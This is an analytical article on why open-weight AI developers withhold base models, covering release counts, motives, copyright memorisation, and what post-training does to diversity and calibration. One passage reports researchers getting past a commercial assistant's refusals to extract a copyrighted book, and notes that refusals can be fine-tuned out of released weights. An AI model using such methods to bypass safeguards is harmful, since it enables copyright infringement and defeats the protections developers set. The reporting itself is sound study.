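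In August, a user posted a request headed "Base model, PLEASE!!!" on the page of Qwen3.8-27B. Another user replied that the model used the same base as Qwen3.5-27B, then discovered that Alibaba hadn't released that base. Nothing in the discussion indicates that either user works for Alibaba, so the claim about the shared base may be wrong. If it is right, Alibaba built at least two of its releases on one unpublished checkpoint.

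Qwen's model card for the open version of Qwen3.8 Max describes the download as the post-trained model and says users can't switch off its reasoning. The hosted version can answer without reasoning, and it also accepts images, unlike the open version. So Alibaba withheld some features of the finished product as well as the base model.

The last two releases in this group are American. Thinking Machines Lab published no base for Inkling in July, as described above. Meta's October announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions only the finished model. That announcement is the main evidence that Meta released no base, so the case is weaker than for gpt-oss. Still, Meta had advertised base weights with every main Llama generation, so releasing a base for its largest open model without mentioning it would be odd.

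### Developers that still publish base models

DeepSeek shows that a company can publish a base model at the largest scale and still compete. It released its V4 preview on 24 April 2026, the date NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) gives for the Hugging Face upload. The release included a base model and a finished model for both V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4 Flash, which has 284 billion. All four are under the MIT licence. DeepSeek pretrained both Pro and Flash on more than 32 trillion tokens.

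The V4 card also lists separate benchmark results for the bases, which outsiders can check. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, DeepSeek reports 73.5 for the V4 Pro base and 65.5 for the base of its predecessor, V3.2. The bases and finished models again differ in number format. DeepSeek stores most of the base in eight-bit numbers and the finished model's experts in four-bit numbers, so for this model the base is the larger file.

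In August DeepSeek replaced the V4 Pro preview with a new version. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) describes an added module that speeds up text generation but doesn't mention whether DeepSeek pretrained the model further. If DeepSeek changed only the post-training, the April base is still the right starting point for studying the new version. Otherwise the April base is an earlier stage of the model, as the K2 base is for K2.5.

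Google publishes Gemma 4 in pretrained and instruction-trained versions, as it did with earlier Gemma models. In December 2025, Nvidia released a base model for Nemotron 3 Nano, and Mistral released one for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's smaller Ministral 3 models come in base, instruct and reasoning variants, according to a collection description on Hugging Face. Providing a base model is part of the purpose of the fully open Olmo 3 and Apertus releases.

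Very small models often have a base model too. Their developers expect customers to adapt them, and a base is useful for that. Liquid AI, an American company that builds models for phones and other devices, published a base for its 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5 model. Cohere's 3.35-billion-parameter Tiny Aya has a base and four finished versions, three of them for particular groups of languages, according to Raschka. But Cohere's licence forbids commercial use, so a company can't build a product on that base.

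### Trinity Large and the "TrueBase"

A model with "base" in its name may already have had some of the training that makes a model behave like an assistant. The card for Qwen's 9-billion-parameter base model described it as "pre-trained only" but also listed post-training among its training stages. A developer who wanted to build their own complete post-training process asked on the model's page whether Alibaba had already used instructions, chats or worked solutions in training, but got no reply.

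Alibaba discloses one such step for the larger Qwen base model, which has 35 billion parameters. It trained the markers that separate the turns of a chat so that customers can fine-tune the model efficiently in Alibaba's chat format. The model's card still recommends it for fine-tuning and experiments, not for direct conversation.

Arcee AI, a small American company, dealt with the problem by publishing two base checkpoints of Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters (13 billion active) that it released on 27 January 2026. Trinity-Large-Base is the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is from the same training run after 10 trillion tokens. The Preview version is a lightly post-trained chat model.

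Arcee made two changes between those checkpoints, neither of which applied to TrueBase. It moved to its final data mix, which includes instruction data, and it lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Developers normally lower this rate towards the end of pretraining, a process called decay or annealing, because smaller steps let the model settle and improve its results.

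In the usual research sense, Trinity-Large-Base is the base model and TrueBase is an intermediate checkpoint. TrueBase saw less data and is presumably weaker on most tests, but it is closer to a plain model of text. It also suits anyone who wants to continue pretraining on their own data, because they can keep the learning rate high and choose the final data mix themselves.

Some people who write with base models care a good deal about whether the models have been annealed. *Getting Started with Base Models* warns that annealed models are less useful for direct use and lists the Llama models among them. It suggests two checks. The first is to prompt for random numbers. A model that keeps returning the same few has narrowed its range of outputs, as assistants tend to. The second is to look at the probabilities the model assigns when the text resembles a conversation with an assistant. Neither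 check shows exactly what a developer did, but both work without access to the training data.

### What the count shows

The table lists 20 releases, most of them their developer's largest or best-known open model at the time. "None found" means that no base checkpoint was found for that model, whether or not the developer has announced a decision to withhold one.

| Model | Country | Released | Total parameters | Base weights | Page or download |
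|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | US | July 2023 | 70B | Yes | Meta's base and chat downloads |
| Grok-1 | US | March 2024 | 314B | Yes, base only | xAI's download |
| Phi-3 | US | April 2024 | 3.8B to 14B | No, and none expected | mrfakename |
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | July 2024 | 405B | Yes | *Getting Started with Base Models* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | December 2024 | 70B | Uses the Llama 3.1 base | User8213 |
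| DeepSeek V3 | China | December 2024 | 671B | Yes | DeepSeek's V3-Base download |
| Qwen3-235B | China | April 2025 | 235B | None found; smaller sizes yes | Qwen |
| Kimi K2 | China | July 2025 | 1T | Yes | Moonshot AI |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 120B | None found | OpenAI |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | September 2025 | 70B | Yes | Base and Instruct downloads |
| Olmo 3 32B | US | November 2025 | 32B | Yes | Ai2's base download |
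| Nemotron 3 Nano | US | December 2025 | 32B | Yes | Nvidia's base download |
| Trinity Large | US | January 2026 | 400B | Yes, two checkpoints | Arcee's Base and TrueBase downloads |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | February 2026 | 397B | None found; smaller sizes yes | Qwen |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | April 2026 | 31B | Yes | Google's pretrained download |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | April 2026 | 1.6T | Yes | DeepSeek |
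| Inkling | US | July 2026 | 975B | None found | Thinking Machines Lab's model card |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 2.8T | None found | Moonshot AI |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | China | August 2026 | 2.4T | None found | Qwen |
| Muse Spark Open | US | October 2026 | 816B | None found | Meta |

Four of the five models from 2023 and 2024 came with base weights, excluding Llama 3.3, which reuses an old base. The share fell to four of six in 2025 and three of eight in 2026. In 2026, three of the four models released by the end of April had a base, but none of the four released from July onwards did.

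Smaller models in the table also have a public base more often. Five of the six models below 100 billion parameters have one, compared with three of the six between 100 billion and 500 billion and three of the seven above that. Size can't be the whole explanation, because both models above 500 billion parameters from before 2026 came with a base, while only one of the five from 2026 did. The table also overstates how often small models have a public base, because it concentrates on each developer's main model and so omits Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, two popular smaller models without one.

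The evidence for a difference between countries is less convincing. Seven of the 11 American models have a base version, compared with three of the seven Chinese ones, but Alibaba released three of the four Chinese models without one. In 2026 the figures are two of four for the United States and one of four for China, too few to support a conclusion about either country.

Nineteen selected models can't give a reliable rate for the whole field. The table omits the GLM-5 models, Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, and a few additions could move the 2026 figure in either direction. Llama 4, GLM-4.5 and Mistral Large 3 are also missing. All three are well-known 2025 models that had a base, and adding them would raise that year's count to seven of nine and make the later fall steeper. The most recent entries are the least certain, because a developer can publish a base model months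 after the finished one.

Following the same developers over time gives better evidence of a real change, since it doesn't depend on which companies are in the table. Alibaba published the base of its largest open model with Qwen2.5 but not with Qwen3. Moonshot published its base with K2 but not with K3, and Meta published its base with Llama 4 but apparently not with Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek and Google have kept publishing theirs. In January's Trinity report, Arcee compared its base model with that of GLM-4.5, which was old by then. Raschka assumed that Arcee had chosen it because so many companies now share only their fine-tuned models.

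## Why developers keep the base model back

Developers of the largest open-weight models have said almost nothing about why they withhold the base model, and Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab seem never to have published a reason. Most explanations therefore rest on what these companies do or on what commentators infer. The best-supported explanation is that few people use very large base models, so developers have little reason to release them. Competition probably plays a part too, at least at Alibaba. Legal risk is a plausible reason, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced any developer, and withholding the base model may not reduce that risk much.

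### What developers have said

Users often ask for a missing base model and rarely get an answer. Six discussions on Qwen3-32B's Hugging Face page request one. The latest, *WHEN WILL THE BASE MODEL BE RELEASED?*, appeared about six months after the first. Microsoft did confirm in the Phi-3 discussion that it did not expect to release a base model, but gave no reason when a user asked why.

OpenAI has come closest to explaining why developers withhold base models. The *gpt-oss model card* warns that determined attackers could fine-tune released weights to get around refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. But this concern applies to releasing any weights, including those of the finished models OpenAI did release, so it doesn't explain why the base model in particular should be withheld.

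Developers also face little pressure to explain, because the omission is easy to miss. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, praised Alibaba in April 2025 for publishing base models with Qwen3. Five days after the release, he added a correction to his article *Qwen 3* (2025) because he had just learned that the base models for the two largest versions were missing, which he called surprising. When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, he wrote in the newsletter that anyone following the field would have expected it to come without a base model.

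A developer's silence about why it withheld a base model is poor evidence for any particular motive. The company may be worried about lawsuits and unwilling to say so, or it may have seen no need to upload another very large file and had nothing to announce.

### Low demand for large base models

Moonshot published both the base and the finished version of Kimi K2, which allows a direct comparison of their downloads. The table shows recent downloads and likes from Moonshot AI's collection page, last updated on 14 November 2025.

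| Model | Released | Recent downloads | Share of downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 220,000 | 64% | 1,610 |
| K2 Instruct | July 2025 | 96,300 | 28% | 2,300 |
| K2 Instruct, September update | September 2025 | 20,800 | 6% | 656 |
| K2 Base | July 2025 | 4,700 | 1% | 284 |

The fairest comparison is between K2 Base and the first K2 Instruct, because Moonshot released them together. K2 Instruct had about 20 times as many downloads as K2 Base. K2 Thinking had only just come out, so its download count probably includes a rush of people trying it.

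Downloads are a rough measure of how much a base matters. Hosting companies and automated systems may fetch the same finished model many times, while a laboratory that wants to train on a base needs to download it only once. The base also received about six percent of the likes, a larger share than it had of the downloads. And one user of a base can turn it into a model that many people use. For example, Moonshot built K2.5 by continuing to train K2 Base, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*. Still, a 20-to-one download ratio is large, and Moonshot would have known its own figures when it decided what to publish with Kimi K3.

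Demand is low in large part because these models are so big. K2 Base has a trillion parameters, and few universities or small companies can afford to train anything that large. According to Interconnects, the best models for researchers and tinkerers are dense base models with one to seven billion parameters. Alibaba publishes base models in that range, so it can serve most researchers while withholding the base versions of its strongest models.

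Commercial users need base models less than they once did. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert describes a boom in companies fine-tuning finished open models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash or the smaller Inkling, for their own agents. Turning a base model into a general agent that can reason is becoming a specialised and rather secretive craft, as large-scale pretraining did a few years earlier. A company that wants an agent to process insurance claims would rather start from a model that can already use tools. Lambert sees the decline in published base models as part of this trend.

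Thinking Machines Lab has demonstrated that a finished model can be a useful starting point for fine-tuning. The company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to write without the letter "e". Inkling planned the job, generated the training data and a test, and ran the training through Tinker. A base model would have been much harder to use this way, because it has not been trained to follow instructions or use tools. Thinking Machines Lab also encourages customers to chat with Inkling to get a feel for it before choosing it, and few would get much from chatting with its base model.

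Low demand is a less convincing explanation for Qwen3-32B. Interconnects describes models of around that size as very popular, and people kept requesting the base model for months. The group that retrained the finished model because it had no base wanted to keep Qwen3's acquired style out of its later work. Alibaba had the checkpoint and must have known that people wanted it, so it probably had some other reason to withhold it.

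### Competition

A rival that obtains a strong base model can skip the most expensive part of training. It can then apply its own post-training and sell the result without inheriting the original developer's style or refusals.

Alibaba's choices with Qwen3 fit this explanation well. Of the eight models, it withheld the bases of only the 235-billion and 32-billion-parameter ones, the same two it put through its full post-training sequence. That sequence began with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, continued with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and ended with reinforcement learning on preferences. The six smaller models went through "strong-to-weak distillation", which needs less compute and which Interconnects takes to be mostly training on the larger models' outputs.

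Alibaba's published scores for the Qwen3 base models were also close to those of Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3. Lambert concluded that developers now distinguished themselves through post-training, which could raise scores on some tests from around 40 percent to around 80 percent. If so, a competitor with the 235-billion-parameter base could have begun post-training, Alibaba's most valuable work, from the same starting point. However, the two withheld bases belong to the largest models of their kinds, so Alibaba may have withheld them because of their size.

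Few companies have enough staff to take full advantage of such a base model, and those that do compete with Alibaba. Junyang Lin, then on the Qwen team, told a workshop panel that making a good general-purpose model takes roughly 100 people.

The weakness of this strategy is that the finished weights also contain the results of pretraining, which rivals can build on. The best-documented case is Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents. It launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

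Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built Composer 2 from K2.5. Cursor chose K2.5 after comparing models on their knowledge of programming, their ability to predict Cursor's private code and track a program's state, and their efficiency. It then continued pretraining on data that was mostly code, first on sequences of 32,000 tokens and then of 256,000. Next, it did a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing bugs in several programming languages. Cursor describes these scores as comparable to those of the best systems at the time.

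Cursor calls K2.5 its "base model", but only in the sense that it built its product on K2.5. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry found only the finished model's weights. Unless Moonshot privately supplied an earlier checkpoint, Cursor took a finished assistant and trained it into a different one. It could have started from the public K2 Base but chose the newer model, which had much more pretraining. Cursor apparently found a better finished model more useful than an older base model.

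Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the model it started from, Moonshot's K2.5. Cursor therefore used roughly three times as much compute on its own training as Moonshot had used to produce K2.5. The lack of a K2.5 base model may have made some of that training harder, but it didn't prevent it.

Moonshot did not seem to mind either. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor on its launch and called this "the open model ecosystem we love to support". It added that Cursor had used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot may have been earning money from the arrangement, though the statement doesn't give the terms. Any such income may not last, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is now training new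 models from scratch.

A competitor can also learn from a finished model without building on its weights, as Thinking Machines Lab did when it trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5. A base model would have been little use because the company wanted examples of good answers.

Withholding the base model protects a developer only partly. Developers may do it anyway, since they lose little by it and it could slow a rival down.

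Interconnects links the decline in published base models to the growing use of licences that give the developer a share of the revenue when other companies sell a model or build products on it. Kimi K3 has a licence with commercial conditions and no public base. But gpt-oss and Inkling also lack a public base, and their Apache 2.0 licences require no payment. A developer could release a base under a revenue-sharing licence just as easily. More likely, both trends result from the need to recover the rising cost of training.

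### Blurred stages and unflattering results

Mid-training data now commonly includes instructions and reasoning traces, so a developer might find it hard to say which checkpoint is the base model. Interconnects called the term "very messy" for this reason, and noted that nobody had published research on what makes a base model generally useful for post-training. Developers prepare base models for their own next stage of training, so the result may not be very useful to an outsider with different plans.

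Composer 2 shows how confusing the labels can get. Cursor says it continued pretraining the model to provide a base model for reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning began, the model had already been through Moonshot's pretraining and post-training, Cursor's additional pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning. Lambert suggests that the field may eventually rename the stages and treat reasoning training as a separate step between pretraining and post-training.

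Developers can still publish a base model when it is hard to define. Arcee dealt with this problem for Trinity Large by releasing two checkpoints and explaining how they differ. Alibaba identified the base of Qwen3-235B when it published the base's benchmark scores. Post-training has to start from some checkpoint, and the developer can upload that one.

Developers may also hold back base models to protect their reputation. A base model makes a poor chatbot and scores much worse than the finished model on tests of reasoning, so someone who downloads it by mistake might conclude that the developer's model is bad. Such mix-ups seem possible, since one visitor to the page for Qwen's finished 32-billion-parameter model asked whether it was "a base model or instruct model???"

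A clear label, such as the one on the model card for Qwen's 35-billion-parameter base, removes most of this risk. Embarrassment also doesn't easily explain why Alibaba published scores for the Qwen3-235B base but withheld its weights. Alibaba may not have wanted outsiders to run their own tests, but there is no evidence for that.

### Copyright and memorised text

A base model given the first half of a page from a famous novel may well continue with the second half. Post-training makes this less likely, and some developers also train their models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. A developer facing copyright claims might therefore prefer to release only the post-trained model.

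Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of particular books such models had memorised. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. Anyone with the weights can compute this without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens:

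p = p(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉).

For the result to exceed 50 percent, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 percent on average. A model is very unlikely to reach that level by guessing.

By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4 percent for the largest version of the original Llama. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Most of the models had memorised little of most books, so the legal exposure depends heavily on the model and on who is suing.

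Post-training doesn't reliably prevent a model from reproducing books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the first Harry Potter book from four closed commercial assistants. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of it nearly word for word, though the researchers made no attempt to bypass its safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent after they found prompts that got past its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 percent. Good post-training can evidently make extraction harder, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the refusals away.

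Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can be a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics memorised in the weights were reproductions under copyright law. That month the High Court in London ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights didn't store the images it was trained on. Both were first-instance decisions, and they concerned different kinds of model under different laws.

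If other courts follow the Munich ruling, withholding the base model will do little to reduce a developer's legal risk, because the finished weights it publishes can contain the same memorised text. If liability instead depends mainly on what a model produces, releasing a base model that readily continues a novel adds some risk. The legal argument for withholding the base is therefore stronger under the second view, which is more favourable to developers.

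In 2025, Interconnects mentioned copyright suits as a particular risk for American companies, because a company can't take back a model after releasing it. If this were a major reason for withholding base models, American developers should withhold them more often than Chinese ones. The releases counted earlier show no such pattern, though there are too few to rule one out.

### Why some developers publish a base

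Some organisations gain from uses of their base models that a competitor might fear. Nvidia sells processors to almost everyone who trains models, so another company building on a Nemotron base is a potential customer. Nvidia is reportedly spending $26 billion on its open-model effort, according to Interconnects. Lambert thinks the investment has to pay for itself within a few years by increasing demand for Nvidia's chips. If it doesn't, Nvidia will have less reason to publish so much.

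Standing among researchers is another incentive to release base models. Interconnects told OpenAI that releasing the gpt-oss base models could have earned researchers' goodwill, and predicted that without them researchers would keep using Qwen almost exclusively. Ai2 is a research institute, and base models and intermediate checkpoints are a large part of what it offers. A company can earn much of the same goodwill by releasing small base models, with less competitive risk, which may be why Alibaba continues to do so.

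Public language projects have a different aim. The consortium behind Apertus wants others to adapt its model, including to languages that commercial developers neglect. A base model suits this well because a team can continue pretraining it on text in their own language before teaching it how to behave. Governments are increasingly interested in having their own models, which could increase demand for such bases. *Latest open artifacts (#22)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists Cohere, Mistral and Trillion Labs among the developers with such national ambitions.

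Developers that sell fine-tuning don't always publish their base models. Thinking Machines Lab built its business on customization but released Inkling only as a finished model, without the base. Its customers pay to adapt a working assistant.

DeepSeek's reasons for publishing its base models are harder to identify. Brand and Lambert class it as a "pure" model maker, a company whose stated goal is to train models at or near the frontier. It has no chip business to promote, and it sells access to its models in the same market as Moonshot. Yet it publishes even its largest base models under a licence that lets any competitor build on them without paying. Competition evidently doesn't force a developer of very large models to withhold the base, even if it helps to explain why Alibaba does.

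## What post-training changes, and why the base cannot be read back from it

A post-trained model is an altered copy of its base. Nobody can recover the base from that copy alone, because different bases can lead to the same post-trained model, as the simplest theory of reinforcement learning implies. Comparisons of published bases with their post-trained versions also show that the changes vary so much between models and tasks that no general correction would undo them.

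### Reward, penalty and starting point

If RL did nothing but maximise reward, the ideal model would give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward would cause it. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the model that RL started from. For a given prompt, training then maximises

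average reward − β × KL(p, p₀).

Here p₀ is the starting model and p is the model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. It is the average of log(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the answers y that the model in training gives. The number β sets the price of moving away, so a large β keeps the model close to its start. The best possible result is

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

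where p*(y) is the final probability of answer y, p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward and exp is the exponential function. Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and research on language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

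Suppose a base model gives answer A 20 percent of the time and answer B 80 percent. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and β is 0.5. Multiplying A's probability by exp(1 / 0.5), which is about 7.39, gives 1.48. Multiplying B's by exp(0), which is 1, leaves it at 0.80. The sum is 2.28, so A's new probability is 1.48 / 2.28, or about 65 percent.

A base that gives each answer half the time also ends up at 65 percent for A if the reward for A is only 0.31. A's factor is then exp(0.31 / 0.5), about 1.86, which gives 0.93 for A and 0.50 for B, and 0.93 is 65 percent of the total. A base that gave A only 5 percent of the time would reach 65 percent too, with a reward of about 1.78. Someone who sees only the 65 percent can't tell which base it came from.

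Korbak and colleagues describe the process as Bayesian inference, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. The same final belief can come from a strong prior and weak evidence or from a weak prior and strong evidence. But a given starting model and reward have exactly one best result whenever β is above zero, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula to give the reward:

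r(y) = β × log(p*(y) / p₀(y)) + β × log Z.

This step is the basis of DPO, the preference-tuning method that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. It also shows that an outsider cannot calculate the starting model's probabilities from the finished model alone, because the calculation also requires the reward and β. Nor can an outsider calculate the reward from the finished model alone, because that requires the starting model and β as well, and even then it gives the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

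### Where real training departs from the formula

Publishing the reward model would still not reveal the base this way, because RL rarely starts from it. Rafailov and colleagues take p₀ to be the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as does the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Dividing out the reward would therefore recover the SFT model at best. SFT also pulls different bases towards the same example answers, which removes further traces of each base.

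Training also doesn't reach the ideal result. The textbook describes PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, as having many components and only approximately optimising the objective. The reward often comes from an imperfect model of human preferences, and without a penalty, the model being trained can settle on a narrow set of answers that exploit the preference model's mistakes.

Some developers leave the penalty out. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Ai2 used none in the RL stage for the Think and Instruct lines of Olmo 3. When β is zero, the formula has no solution of this kind, and the ideal model would give only the answers with the highest reward. In practice, training stops well before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reported that explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping early.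 The final model then depends on the number of steps, the prompts and the answers the model happened to generate, and an outsider would need to know all of these to reverse the training.

### Less varied answers

The formula predicts that RL will often make a model's answers less varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. First, probability depends exponentially on reward, so a modest difference in reward can produce a large difference in probability. If β in the first example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, A would end up with 99.98 percent of the probability. Second, answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. If a model gives one correct solution four times as often as another, ideal training preserves that four-to-one ratio whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for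 good answers that the starting model seldom gives.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the objective of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. On either account, variety should disappear during RL, but in Olmo 3 most of it was gone before RL began.

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

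| Line of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base to RL, kept nearly all of the variety. The Think line lost most of its variety in SFT, when it learned from reasoning traces that only two other models had written. Ai2 began the Instruct line from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and trained it on a broader set of sources, which brought some variety back. The training data therefore seem to matter at least as much as the method, though the two lines differ in too many ways to separate the causes fully. RL did have a large effect on one task, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where it removed 37 percent of the base's diversity from the Instruct line.

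All the models ran at a sampling temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. The recommended temperature for the base is 1.0, and its answers would probably have varied even more at that setting.

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured the decline again using only correct answers. On MBPP, a programming test, 38 percent of the decline remained, so most of it came from the removal of wrong answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83 percent remained. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base's more than 97 percent of the time, but the finished models' stories resembled each other far more than the base's did.

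Results also depend on what a researcher counts as variety. The Think model's stories used a wider range of words than the base's but were more alike in meaning. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) collects other studies with conflicting results. In one study of open-ended programming, preference-tuned models produced a greater variety of working programs than their bases, mainly because more of their programs worked.

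Changing how one uses the finished model doesn't restore the variety of its answers, because the narrowing is in the weights. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but the answers stayed about as similar to one another as before.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. OpenAI's GPT-4 report is the usual historical reference for the finding that post-training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the observation that instruction tuning and RL from human feedback worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

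Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why a base model's confidence tends to match its accuracy. Suppose a base model is 70 percent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its prediction error. Pretraining tends to find easy improvements like this, but training for reward or preference does not.

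To test this, the Apple researchers took 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, which ranged from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version with only SFT stayed fairly close to the base, while the version that also had DPO was much worse. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same kind of prediction error as pretraining. It also suggests that the stage that most narrows a model's answers need not be the one that spoils its calibration.

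Multiple-choice tests show the same pattern in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their finished versions on MMLU, a 57-subject knowledge test. They sorted the models' answers into ten bands by confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for the base models. It rose to 19 for the finished models with the same plain prompt, and to 22 in their normal chat format. Accuracy rose by about five points over the same comparison.

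| Model | Gap, base | Gap, finished model in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 |

The gap roughly doubled in the larger Llama and grew almost sevenfold in the smaller Gemma. An outsider with only the finished model cannot know which adjustment would restore the base's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a partial remedy. The finished models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, and presenting it as the user's improved calibration. This makes the finished model more useful, but it remains less well calibrated than the base.

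Developers can also design post-training to improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own confidence as the reward and reported better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy. The harm to calibration therefore comes from what developers usually reward, and a finished model's calibration does not reliably indicate that of its base model.

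### What changes inside the network

Post-training might change what a model knows about a text, or only how it uses that knowledge in an answer. In *Represented but misread*, published on 19 November 2026, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam tried to distinguish between these possibilities. He compared the base and post-trained versions of six models from four developers, ranging from 4 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen3 8B, the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and Apertus 1.5 8B. For OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus, he could also test the checkpoints between the stages of post-training.

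The main task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock used 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries, most of them unpublished or otherwise unlikely to be in the training data. To measure each model's answer, he compared the probabilities it gave to the German words for "human" and "AI". He also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activations.

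He scored both with d′, a measure of how well a judge separates two groups. Zero is chance, and a negative value means the judge ranks the texts the wrong way round. The probes did well, with median scores of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper passages and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers often scored near zero or below, so they didn't reflect information that was in the network. That information was fairly simple, since classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes.

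Post-training made the answers worse on average. With identical prompts, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six models was −0.34 (95 percent confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). With three different wordings of the prompt, the average change was similar, at −0.29, but d′ fell with all three in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The decline is a tendency across models and can't be used to predict what happened to any one of them. In most cases where Laubrock could follow the stages, the decline came with SFT. Apertus's d′ on the summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and barely changed after that.

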